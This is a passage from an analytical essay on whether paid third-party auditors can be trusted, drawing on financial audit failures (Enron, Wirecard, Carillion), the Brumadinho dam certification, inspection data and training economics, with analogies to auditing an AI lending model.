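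The same pattern appears in a milder form among better-known firms. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

### Auditors who believe their own reports

Somebody who writes down a pollution reading without taking a measurement knows that it is false, but Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is the exception. In their view, most biased auditors sincerely reach the conclusion that suits the client.

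Psychologists have found that people with a stake in the answer look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and examine contrary evidence more critically when they can't ignore it. Professionals do this too. People are also more willing to approve a biased proposal that someone else has made than to make one themselves, and auditors spend most of their time judging accounts that the client has prepared. An AI auditor who starts from a lender's own test of its model's fairness would be in much the same position.

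This bias can grow over several years. In the first year, the auditor approves an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor would have to criticise its own earlier decision to object. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding the violation together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

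If they are right, the reputation defence is incomplete. The auditor that weighed 16 million against 200 million knew it was hiding something, but one that sincerely thinks the accounts are acceptable has no reason to consider the penalty. Raising the penalty to 500 million may therefore not change the report. Bigger penalties could still help by making audit firms double-check their partners' judgments.

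The accounting profession has long relied on personal integrity to deal with conflicts of interest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* quotes the profession's American code of ethics, under which members should be free of such conflicts and should not subordinate their judgment to others. Many auditors no doubt try to follow the code, but their confidence that they succeed is weak evidence that they do, because someone with an unconscious bias would be equally confident.

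*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports laboratory experiments in which associating with an interested party changed people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed what they said. It is harder to know how large this effect is in a real audit, where colleagues review the work and the rules limit what anyone can conclude. Moore and colleagues conceded in their 2006 article that there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality.

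This led to a dispute over how much proof reform requires. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) describe their critic Nelson as wanting to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system, and reply that doing nothing is the greater risk. The Gujarat experiment, published seven years later, supports their view that a conflict of interest can ruin an audit market. But its auditors responded quickly to money and monitoring, as they would if they had been lying on purpose, which complicates another part of their argument.

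### The Brumadinho dam

Opinion shopping means replacing an auditor, or threatening to, in order to get a more favourable report. The most serious recent allegation concerns a dam in Brumadinho, Brazil, where the mining company Vale stored waste from its iron ore mine. The dam collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people.

Mining companies need someone to declare their dams stable, and Vale changed certifiers before its dam at Brumadinho collapsed. According to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD certified the dam four months before it failed, despite documented signs of structural problems. ECCHR is a legal organisation that campaigns for the victims. TÜV SÜD's employees allegedly noticed that the dam fell short of the required stability factor, then used a new and faulty calculation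 method that let it pass, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

In April 2022 the SEC (2022) charged the Brazilian mining company Vale with manipulating dam safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. The complaint alleged that Vale used unreliable laboratory data and concealed important information from its safety auditors, and it listed the removal of auditors as part of the fraud (NYU SEED). Vale initially denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022). In March 2023 it agreed to pay \$55.9 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying them (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay \$56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety*, 2023).

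Courts are still examining what happened. A Brazilian criminal trial opened in February 2026. Its hearings will last until May 2027, after which eleven former Vale directors, managers and engineers and four TÜV SÜD employees could face a jury (Agência Brasil, 2026). In Munich, about 1,500 survivors and relatives are claiming some 600 million euros from TÜV SÜD (ECCHR, *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*). When that case resumed on 2 December 2026, one of the questions was what a TÜV SÜD engineer had known about the dam (Rhein-Zeitung, *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*, 2026). Munich prosecutors have not yet decided whether to bring charges.

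If true, the accusations are a problem for DeAngelo's argument about size. TÜV SÜD is a multinational company whose business depends on people trusting its certificates, so it had far more to lose than it could have earned from one dam. The people who dealt with Vale may have had different incentives from the company, like the partner in the earlier example, or they may have persuaded themselves that the new calculation was reasonable. What the engineer knew matters a great deal for legal guilt, but it did not change the danger to the people living below the dam.

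There is no good estimate of how common opinion shopping is. Studies cited by Moore and colleagues found that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but some of them may have switched because of disputes over fees or the quality of the work. Counting these changes would also miss any auditor that softened its report because it expected to lose the client otherwise.

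Most clients may not want a lenient auditor. In a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, Erinc and a co-author, Angela Pettinicchio, studied how companies choose among auditors with different results in inspections by the US audit regulator. On average, clients preferred auditors who did better. This supports the market argument and fits the idea that honest companies want readers to believe their reports. But an auditor's honesty matters most at the few companies with something serious to hide, and the average reveals little about which auditors those companies prefer.

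### The dispute over consulting fees

In the 1990s the large accounting firms also sold a lot of consulting to the companies they audited. Moore and colleagues cite figures showing that by 1999, non-audit services brought in 66% of the major firms' revenues and 70% of their profits. If money from the client biases auditors, those who earn the most from consulting should be the most lenient. Researchers could test this once US companies had to disclose these fees.

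DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may soon fail. They found no significant link between how often auditors gave these warnings and the consulting, audit or total fees they received. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid more for consulting showed more signs of earnings management, which means using the discretion in accounting rules to reach a desired profit. Moore and colleagues cite the paper by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson and two others as evidence of bias, but they also cite six papers that make that conclusion controversial.

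Both results can be correct, because the two decisions expose an auditor to different risks. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and the creditors have a reason to sue. The client is also worth less to the auditor, since a company near failure may not pay for many more audits. If the expected future profit from the client in the earlier example were 2 million instead of 16 million, the auditor should give the warning if the chance of being caught is above 1%.

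Earnings management involves many small judgments, such as how many customers won't pay their bills. Each estimate may be defensible, and nobody may ever prove that the auditor should have rejected it. If a healthy client is worth 16 million to the auditor and the chance of being caught is 3%, the auditor gains by staying silent. The same auditor could therefore be strict about bankruptcies and lenient about estimates. The psychological explanation makes a similar prediction, since a sincere person has more room for bias when the evidence is ambiguous.

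Other explanations could also reconcile the studies. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing or reorganising, which can make their accounts look unusual even if the auditor is not lenient. Consulting may also teach the auditor about the client, which could improve the audit and offset some of the bias. Going-concern opinions may be too coarse a measure to detect small changes in leniency.

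Later research did not settle the question. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned more from other services were less likely to give going-concern warnings to distressed clients. This contradicts DeFond and colleagues, who used the same measure. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies*, which examined 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, apparently found no significant relationship. The effect of consulting fees on these warnings is probably small or limited to certain places and clients.

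Even a firm finding of no effect would not show that having clients pay their auditors is harmless. Every company in these studies chose and paid its own auditor, so the studies compare auditors paid more by their clients with auditors paid less. They cannot show what the same auditors would have reported if someone else had hired them. Of the studies discussed here, only the Gujarat experiment changed who hired the auditors, and it made three other changes at the same time.

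An audit of our lender's model would be more like a review of accounting estimates than a bankruptcy warning. The auditor has to decide which groups of applicants to compare, how large a difference in refusals counts as a fault, and whether the lender's explanation for the difference is good enough. A lenient answer to any of these questions may be defensible, and no later event is certain to expose it.

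## How often financial auditors miss what they are paid to find

An honest auditor can still miss faults. The market argument's third premise is that firms selling review can find the faults that matter to readers. Financial auditing is a favourable test of this premise, because accountants have detailed standards, long experience, and regulators who inspect their work.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

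Enron, an energy trading company, reported fast-growing profits in the late 1990s. Some of the growth came from partnerships that Enron treated as separate businesses, which kept their debts and losses out of its own accounts. Its finance chief ran several of them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms at the time, advised on some of these arrangements before approving them.

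Enron was one of Andersen's biggest clients and paid it more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Andersen's staff worked permanently in Enron's building, and some of Enron's accounting managers had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off the work. Andersen had the skill to see the problem but gave in to its client.

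Enron disclosed an SEC inquiry in October 2001 and was bankrupt by December. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with starting the exposure, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower. It puts the fines and settlements in the case at \$7.4 billion.

Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies. The criminal case was about the destroyed documents, so it did not establish how bad the audits were.

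It is unclear whether Andersen was worse than its competitors. Dyck and colleagues cite two studies documenting that its work was known to have deteriorated before Enron, though it had not lost market share. The SEC had also suspended an Andersen partner over audits of another client, Waste Management, and Andersen later promoted him. But Eisenberg and Macey found that Andersen's clients performed no worse than other companies after allowing for size, region and industry. Krishnan and Visvanathan did find more earnings management among clients of Andersen's Houston office than among clients of other large firms' Houston offices. This fits the earlier point that a partner or office can depend on a client much more than the whole firm does.

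### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash and half of its revenue did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). EY, one of the four large audit firms left after Andersen's collapse, had given Wirecard clean audit reports.

Auditors can check a bank balance by writing to the bank, which replies to them directly so that the client cannot alter the answer. Wirecard said that trustees held much of its cash in Asian bank accounts. After the company collapsed, the Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had gone about three years without obtaining confirmation from the Singapore bank that supposedly held a large part of this cash. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The money supposedly moved later to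 two banks in the Philippines, and when EY's staff approached them in 2020, the banks said that the account documents were false.

Andersen had faced complicated questions about when a partnership is independent, but in the Wirecard case a junior employee could have written to the Singapore bank. The case is therefore evidence that expertise does not guarantee a good review. A separate auditor, Byrne Curtin Kelly, which has since closed, also gave clean reports on Wirecard's British and Irish subsidiary for 2016 and 2017. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA (2023), fined one of the firm's partners €19,500 after he admitted breaches.

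Germany's audit regulator, Apas, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Apas fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, with an exemption for renewals, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. It also fined five current and former employees. The Irish Times reported that Apas made no formal decision on whether EY had acted with intent or negligence. Losing customers may have hurt EY more than the fine, since Commerzbank, KfW and DWS all turned away from the firm.

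Wirecard investors are still trying to recover their losses. In February 2025 a Munich court made it less likely that thousands of shareholders would get compensation from EY, and Germany's top civil court upheld that decision in October 2026 (Abendzeitung, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). The top court held that investors could not bring their claims against EY as a single model case. Their lawyers welcomed this because they can now resume individual suits that had been on hold (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). In the separate criminal trial over Wirecard's alleged fraud, the Munich court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after four years of hearings (*WDH/Wirecard*, 2026).

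### Carillion and KPMG

A construction company reports profit on a project before finishing it, so its accounts depend on forecasts. Suppose it has a £100 million contract, expects to spend £90 million, and is halfway through. It reports a profit of £5 million, half of what it expects to make. If it then raises its cost forecast to £110 million, it must report the entire expected loss of £10 million at once.

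Carillion, a large British construction and services company, had many such contracts. According to the *Final Notice* (2026) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in December 2016 the team building the Royal Liverpool University Hospital expected the project to lose £21 million, while Carillion was forecasting a profit of £13.6 million. By April 2017, managers in the construction division were reporting that their budgets included just over £310 million of income they thought the company was unlikely to recover. Senior executives received these warnings but kept them from the board and its audit committee.

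In its 2016 audit of Carillion, KPMG identified a possible downside of more than £250 million on the riskiest contracts, and more than £600 million when other doubtful contracts were included. It still accepted a £50.1 million provision for losses as reasonable, according to the *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* from the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator. KPMG's own actuaries also thought that Carillion had valued its pension debts on extremely weak assumptions, and that moving some of these assumptions to the middle of the normal range would add at least £200 million to the debts.

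KPMG signed a clean report on Carillion's accounts on 1 March 2017. In July, the company announced an expected provision of £845 million, which wiped out about six years of profits. Its shares fell by 70% in three days, and it went into liquidation the following January.

The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) found that the auditors failed to challenge the estimates of Carillion's management, even where those estimates looked unreasonable. Carillion was a very important client for KPMG and for key members of the audit team, which put their objectivity at risk. Staff finished some audit work more than six weeks after KPMG signed its report, then filed it as if they had done it beforehand. The FRC found that most of the breaches in these audits were not deliberate and none were dishonest. This is roughly what the psychological account of bias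 would predict, though carelessness would also explain much of it.

The FRC gave KPMG two fines totalling £30 million, reduced to £21 million for cooperation. The larger fine was a record for the regulator. The FRC also fined Peter Meehan, the partner in charge, £350,000 and excluded him from his professional body for ten years. The year before, it had fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million, according to Accountancy Today's *FRC fines KPMG £14.4m and bans partners over Carillion audit* (2022). In that case, KPMG's staff had given misleading information to FRC inspectors reviewing audits of Carillion and another company, Regenersis.

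### What inspectors find

Investigators study disasters, so these cases cannot show how often ordinary audits go wrong. Routine inspections are a better guide. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, reviews samples of audits. Its most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its report without enough suitable evidence to support its opinion.

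A company's accounts may be correct even when the audit is deficient. An auditor who never counts a company's stock lacks evidence even if every box is in the warehouse. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), an industry body, reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 13% of 312 audits by the six largest US firms in 2025, but only one restatement was tied to the audits they inspected. This is only partly reassuring, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds a mistake, and an auditor without enough evidence is less likely to find it.

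The PCAOB put the deficiency rate across all the firms it inspected at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate varies greatly with firm size. For the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), it was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, as Bill Flook reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. At eight mid-sized firms, inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they checked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits inspected in 2025.

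The sudden improvement at the Big Four has attracted suspicion. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years at the PCAOB, calculates that the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of arising from random variation. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. Kramer suspects the regulator has become more lenient, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

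British results give some support to the more charitable explanation. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspections. Inspectors rated 79% of the audits as good or needing only limited improvements, the same share as the year before, and found that three needed significant improvements, down from ten. At each of the Big Four, at least 89% of inspected audits met this standard of good or needing only limited improvements, for the second year running. Outside the six largest firms, only 46% did. A second regulator thus found fairly few serious problems at the Big Four, although its grades do not match the American ones exactly.

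Regulators often choose audits that look risky, which could make the profession seem worse than it is. But when the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits by the six largest firms this year, it found no significant difference in quality.

Auditors' problems with estimates continued after Carillion. British inspectors found faults in 49% of cases when they reviewed work on impairment (whether an asset is still worth what the accounts claim), most commonly failures to evaluate and challenge management's assumptions. For provisions, which were central at Carillion, they found faults in 30% of cases, down from 50% a year earlier. Large firms' audits are usually competent, but they are least reliable where they require the most judgment.

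### Who uncovers fraud

An inspector can establish that an auditor collected too little evidence, but seldom whether there was a fraud to find. Dyck and colleagues started instead with 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than \$750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They took the cases from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts dismissed or that companies settled for less than \$3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought each one to light.

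In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management and board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) about 14%, and industry regulators and the media 13% each. Auditors did badly given their access to companies' private records, exposing about 10% of the cases, or 7% if larger frauds count for more.

Exposing a fraud was also bad for business. Half of the auditors who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in another way, though the first figure is rough because only about 16 auditors exposed a fraud. But auditors also had a reputation to protect, as Klein would expect, since those with more frauds among their clients found it slightly harder to win new ones.

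Employees in some industries had a stronger incentive to report fraud. A person who reports that a company has defrauded the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where this often applies, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Money evidently encourages people with inside information to come forward, but auditors have the opposite incentive because the companies they audit pay them.

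The study omits cases in which an auditor makes a company correct false accounts before it publishes them, because no lawsuit follows. This is an important omission, which Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that they cannot count frauds that nobody discovered.

### Estimating the fraud nobody saw

The same three economists later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. If $F$ means that a company commits fraud, the true rate of fraud is

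$$\Pr(F)=\frac{\Pr(F\text{ and caught})}{\Pr(\text{caught}\mid F)}$$

Lawsuits and corrected accounts give the numerator, but the denominator, the chance that someone catches a fraud, is normally unknown.

In 2002 all of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. The new firms had good reason to look hard for old problems, and so did journalists, investors and short sellers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 former Andersen clients are committing fraud, and so are 100 of 1,000 other companies. If the extra scrutiny exposes all 100 frauds in the Andersen group, and ordinary scrutiny exposes 33 in the other group, the chance of catching a fraud in normal conditions is 33%.

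The real comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. The economists used four measures of misconduct, counting only cases that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two groups' rates.

| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that auditors brought to light | 21 | 29% |
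| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting or auditing | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate of the detection rate, which combines the first two measures, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, lawsuits later exposed misconduct at 3.4% of large companies. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives a true rate of about 10%. Using the 47% detection rate from the lawsuits would give about 7%. They prefer the lower detection rate because new auditors would not find some of the misconduct behind these lawsuits, such as price fixing, however hard they looked.

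The method assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse. If Andersen's clients had actually committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the true chance of being caught would be $0.33\times1.5$, or about 50%. The economists have fairly good evidence against a difference that large. Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of eight measures, including two scores that use a company's published figures to predict manipulation, whether or not anyone caught it. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of exposed misconduct. This also suggests that the scrutiny exposed misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing it sooner.

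The method also assumes that the scrutiny exposed all fraud among Andersen's former clients. It probably did not expose all of it, so the normal chance of catching fraud is probably lower than the estimated 33%. If the scrutiny found only 80% of the fraud, the chance would be about 26%.

Some of the extra "misconduct" in the restatements may also reflect excessive caution by the new auditors. An auditor that inherits clients from a disgraced firm can blame any error on its predecessor, so it may insist on changing figures that were merely debatable. The economists' estimate that 41% of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year relies on these restatements, and they do not call all of this misreporting severe.

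The 33% detection rate covers everyone who might expose misconduct, not only auditors. The first row of the table comes closest to a rate for auditors alone. It implies that in normal conditions auditors exposed about three in ten of the frauds they would have exposed under intense pressure. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 21 cases, and it describes auditing more than twenty years ago.

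### Audits that prevent fraud

Defenders of auditing object that these studies leave out the frauds that audits deter, and that audits can be very useful even if they catch few of the frauds that still occur. Suppose that 100 companies would falsify their accounts if nobody audited them, and that the prospect of an audit deters 70. If auditors catch 10 of the remaining 30, they detect only a third of actual frauds, but audits have prevented or caught 80 of the 100 potential ones.

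The best reply to the evidence so far is that audits deter misconduct, and some research supports this. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution when their auditors began to report more honestly. Banks also charge audited companies less for loans, which they would have little reason to do if audits achieved nothing. But nobody knows how much fraud audits deter at large public companies, because nearly all of them are audited and there is no comparable group without audits. Deterrence also depends on managers expecting auditors to find something. Knowing that KPMG would examine their contracts every year did not deter Carillion's executives.

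Auditors often add that investors expect too much. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who said that an audit uses information from the company itself to attest to the accuracy of its financial statements. Under auditing standards, an audit provides reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material errors and fraud, and auditors test samples instead of checking everything, so a good audit may miss a clever forgery.

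What auditors find may depend partly on what the rules require of them. After a US standard increased their responsibility for fraud in October 2002, the share of fraud cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%. It is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the standard, because Enron had frightened the whole profession and Andersen's former clients had just changed auditors. Limited duties do not excuse EY or KPMG, since regulators found that both had broken rules that already applied to them.

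It makes little difference to the market argument whether auditors are bad at finding fraud or were never hired to look for it thoroughly. A company that dismisses its own reviewers because it can buy an audit needs that audit to find problems. If the contract covers less than the company thinks, the problems will remain.

### Checking a loan model

Deterrence would help our lender less than it helps investors. An executive who invents revenue knows it and may stop if an auditor is coming, but the lender's managers may not know that their model rejects sound borrowers from one region. An upcoming audit could encourage them to test for this, but if they miss the fault, only the auditor is left to catch it.

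A financial auditor can confirm a balance with a bank, but nobody can confirm whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The closest substitute is probably credit bureau data on whether rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. These data leave out everyone who could not get another loan, and the other loans may have had different terms.

The loan auditor has one advantage over an accountant, who cannot make a company repeat a year of trading under slightly different conditions. With access to the lender's model, the auditor can run it on thousands of invented applications, and could submit pairs that are identical except for the address to see whether the answers change. The test is useful only if the lender uses the same model on real customers, and after Wirecard, an auditor should not take the client's word for that.

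Financial auditors often fail to challenge judgments about impairment and provisions. Auditors of AI face similar judgments, such as which differences in a model's treatment of applicants are justified, and they cannot decide these by running the model. Because their standards are less settled, they will probably do worse on such judgments at first, although they may do better on faults they can reproduce by running the model again.

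## Whether the supply of qualified reviewers grows with demand

A new law or a scandal can double the demand for reviewers within months, but training a reviewer takes years. Until the trainees are ready, firms that win more work can only hire people away from one another or from other jobs. The fourth premise of the market argument is that firms will also train enough new people. Economists have disagreed for decades about when employers have a reason to train people.

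### Who pays for training

According to Kessler and Lülfesmann's summary in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, Gary Becker's theory of portable skills predicts that employers in a competitive labour market will pay for training in skills that workers cannot take to another company, but not in portable ones.

In Becker's theory, trainees pay for portable skills by accepting lower wages. Suppose learning to review loan models costs 100 and raises a person's later pay by 180. An audit firm can pay trainees 100 less than their work is worth, and the trainees still gain 80. The firm loses nothing if they leave. If all training worked like this, the pool of reviewers would not be a commons, because the people who gain from the skills would have paid for them.

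Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver mention two obstacles to Becker's solution. Trainees may not be able to live on such low pay or borrow enough to support themselves, and they may doubt that the employer will teach them what it promised.

Employers also pay for a good deal of portable training, which the simple theory says they should never do. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, explain this by dropping the assumption of a competitive labour market. Changing jobs is costly, and other employers cannot easily tell how good a worker is, so her wage may rise by less than her output when she learns something. If $f(\tau)$ is the output of a worker with an amount of training $\tau$, and $w(\tau)$ is her wage, her employer gains from training her a little more when

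$$f'(\tau) > w'(\tau)$$

that is, when training adds more to output than to pay. In a perfectly competitive market the two sides are equal, and the employer gains nothing. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, describe wages that lag behind output in this way as "compressed".

If a trained worker produces more than she earns, her employer keeps the difference. This gives companies a reason to train workers, but also to poach workers whom other companies have trained, a problem Margaret Stevens analysed in the 1990s.

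Suppose an audit firm spends 100 to train a reviewer, who is then worth 150 more than her wages to any employer in the field. Half of the trained reviewers leave for other employers. The firm therefore expects to gain only 75 from each person it trains, and since it would lose 25, it trains no one. Employers as a group would gain 150 from each trained reviewer, which is more than the training costs, but on average half of that gain would go to the firms that hire the reviewers who leave.

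Now suppose trainees spend part of their time on routine work that clients pay for, such as checking documents, and this work is worth 60 to the firm. The net cost of training falls to 40, and the firm makes a profit even though it loses half of its trainees. If software takes over the routine work, the cost returns to 100 and the firm stops training. This example applies Lovett's argument about entry-level jobs to the firms that are supposed to make up for the shortage.

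In general, the firm trains if

$$(1-q)\,m > c - r$$

where $c$ is the cost of training, $r$ is the value of the trainee's routine work, $m$ is the gap between what a trained reviewer is worth and what she is paid, and $q$ is the chance that she leaves. The table shows how the decision changes with each of them.

| Situation | Cost after routine work | Expected gain | Does the firm train? |
|---|---|---|---|
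| Routine work is worth 60 | 40 | 75 | Yes |
| Routine work is automated | 100 | 75 | No |
| Automated, but only a quarter leave | 100 | 112.5 | Yes |
| Automated, but training costs 70 | 70 | 75 | Yes |
| Automated, but a shortage raises $m$ to 220 | 100 | 110 | Yes |

Training breaks even as long as routine work is worth 25, so the firm would keep training if software took over half of that work. Trainees could also make up the missing 25 by accepting slightly lower pay. An audit firm is likely to lose fewer reviewers if they know its own tools and clients particularly well, and Kessler and Lülfesmann show that an employer who can teach such company-specific skills has more reason to teach general ones too.

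The last row of the table gives the best argument for the market. When reviewers are scarce, clients pay more for them. If the audit firms keep the extra money, they have a stronger reason to train new reviewers. If they compete for staff and the money goes into wages, more people will want to become reviewers and will accept low pay while they learn.

Supply could still take a long time to catch up with demand. A hypothetical field has 1,000 reviewers and loses 8% of them each year, so it needs 80 new ones a year to keep the number steady. Demand then doubles, and firms immediately triple their intake to 240 a year. If training takes three years, the number of reviewers stays at 1,000 until the fourth year, when it rises to 1,160, and it does not reach 2,000 until the twelfth. This timeline is optimistic, since experienced reviewers have to teach the extra trainees while clients are competing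 for their time.

### Graduate hiring at the accounting firms

The large accounting firms train many of the people who later work elsewhere in finance, and in Britain all four have recently hired fewer graduates. KPMG cut its intake by about a third, from 1,399 to 942, according to Accountancy Age's *The Big Four’s new favourite grad is AI* (2025). Scottish Financial News' *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes over entry-level tasks* (2025) reports smaller cuts at Deloitte (1,700 to 1,400), EY (1,800 to 1,600) and PwC (1,600 to 1,500). Together the four firms took on about 1,060 fewer graduates, a drop of 16%.

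Their total British workforces shrank much less, by between 1% and 4% according to the same article, so the firms have mostly been cutting junior jobs. Advertisements for accountancy graduates fell by 44% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 33% for all graduate jobs and 20% for all jobs. Most of the fall in accountancy advertisements therefore reflected a weak graduate market, which may be partly due to AI.

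Accountancy Age also attributes the cuts to weak demand for consulting and partners' wish to protect their own incomes. The firms' graduate schemes include consultants and tax advisers, so the totals don't show how many fewer auditors are in training. City AM's *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes on entry level work* reports that all four have moved more work to India, Malaysia and the Philippines. This is bad for British graduates but doesn't necessarily shrink the world's supply of auditors, because people in those countries now get the practice.

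Broader evidence suggests the same. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older people in the same occupations held up. This is consistent with AI replacing routine work while experience remains in demand, though the comparison cannot fully rule out other causes.

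An Australian accountants' professional body expects the country to be 6,000 accountants short by 2030, mainly because degrees cost so much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Big Four Look Beyond Accountants to AI-Empowered Grads* (2026). In Becker's account, trainees pay for their own skills, and here the cost seems to deter them. But the firms have responded roughly as the market argument predicts. They are recruiting graduates in other subjects, and PwC Australia offers them accelerated accountancy training. The shortage has apparently made it worthwhile for an employer to teach skills that its staff can take to other firms.

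The firms also deny that juniors need the old routine work to learn. In September 2026, Deloitte began a redesigned three-year programme for audit graduates in England and Wales, meant to get them "up the learning curve at a quicker pace", according to ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026). The Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* reports that Allee Bonnard, Deloitte's head of audit in Britain, has said AI can speed up trainees' learning. KPMG's *AI workforce collision* describes the future junior job as an apprenticeship in directing and evaluating AI.

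If they are right, the cost of training falls along with the value of routine work, as in the fourth row of the table. This is plausible, because an apprentice learns little judgment from two years of copying figures between documents, and an AI tutor could give her hundreds of difficult cases in the same time. But the employers making this claim have just cut their graduate intake and have an interest in presenting the cut as good news. The first graduates of Deloitte's new programme will finish in 2029, and it will probably take a few more years to see whether they catch the mistakes that their predecessors would have caught.

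### Europe's medical device certifiers

Companies must get a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation approved by national authorities to examine devices, before they can sell most kinds of medical device in the European Union. Many of these bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays them. An EU regulation passed in 2017 made the examinations stricter and took full effect in May 2021. It also required every notified body to qualify again under tougher rules, so it raised demand and cut supply at the same time.

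The European Commission reported in January 2023 that only 36 notified bodies had qualified. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, and getting a certificate commonly took more than a year. Nearly 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, but the notified bodies expected to issue only about 7,000 new ones by then.

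Parliament and the member states extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others. The number of notified bodies has since grown to about 50, so supply did respond, but it took several years, and patients went on using devices that nobody had examined under the new standard. Manufacturers share the blame, since the Commission found that many were not ready to be examined.

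### The Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors

American defence contractors that handle sensitive information have had to meet government cybersecurity standards for years, but they mostly reported their own compliance, and the reports were unreliable. In 2022, the Defense Department's inspector general found that all ten research contractors it reviewed were violating the standards, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026).

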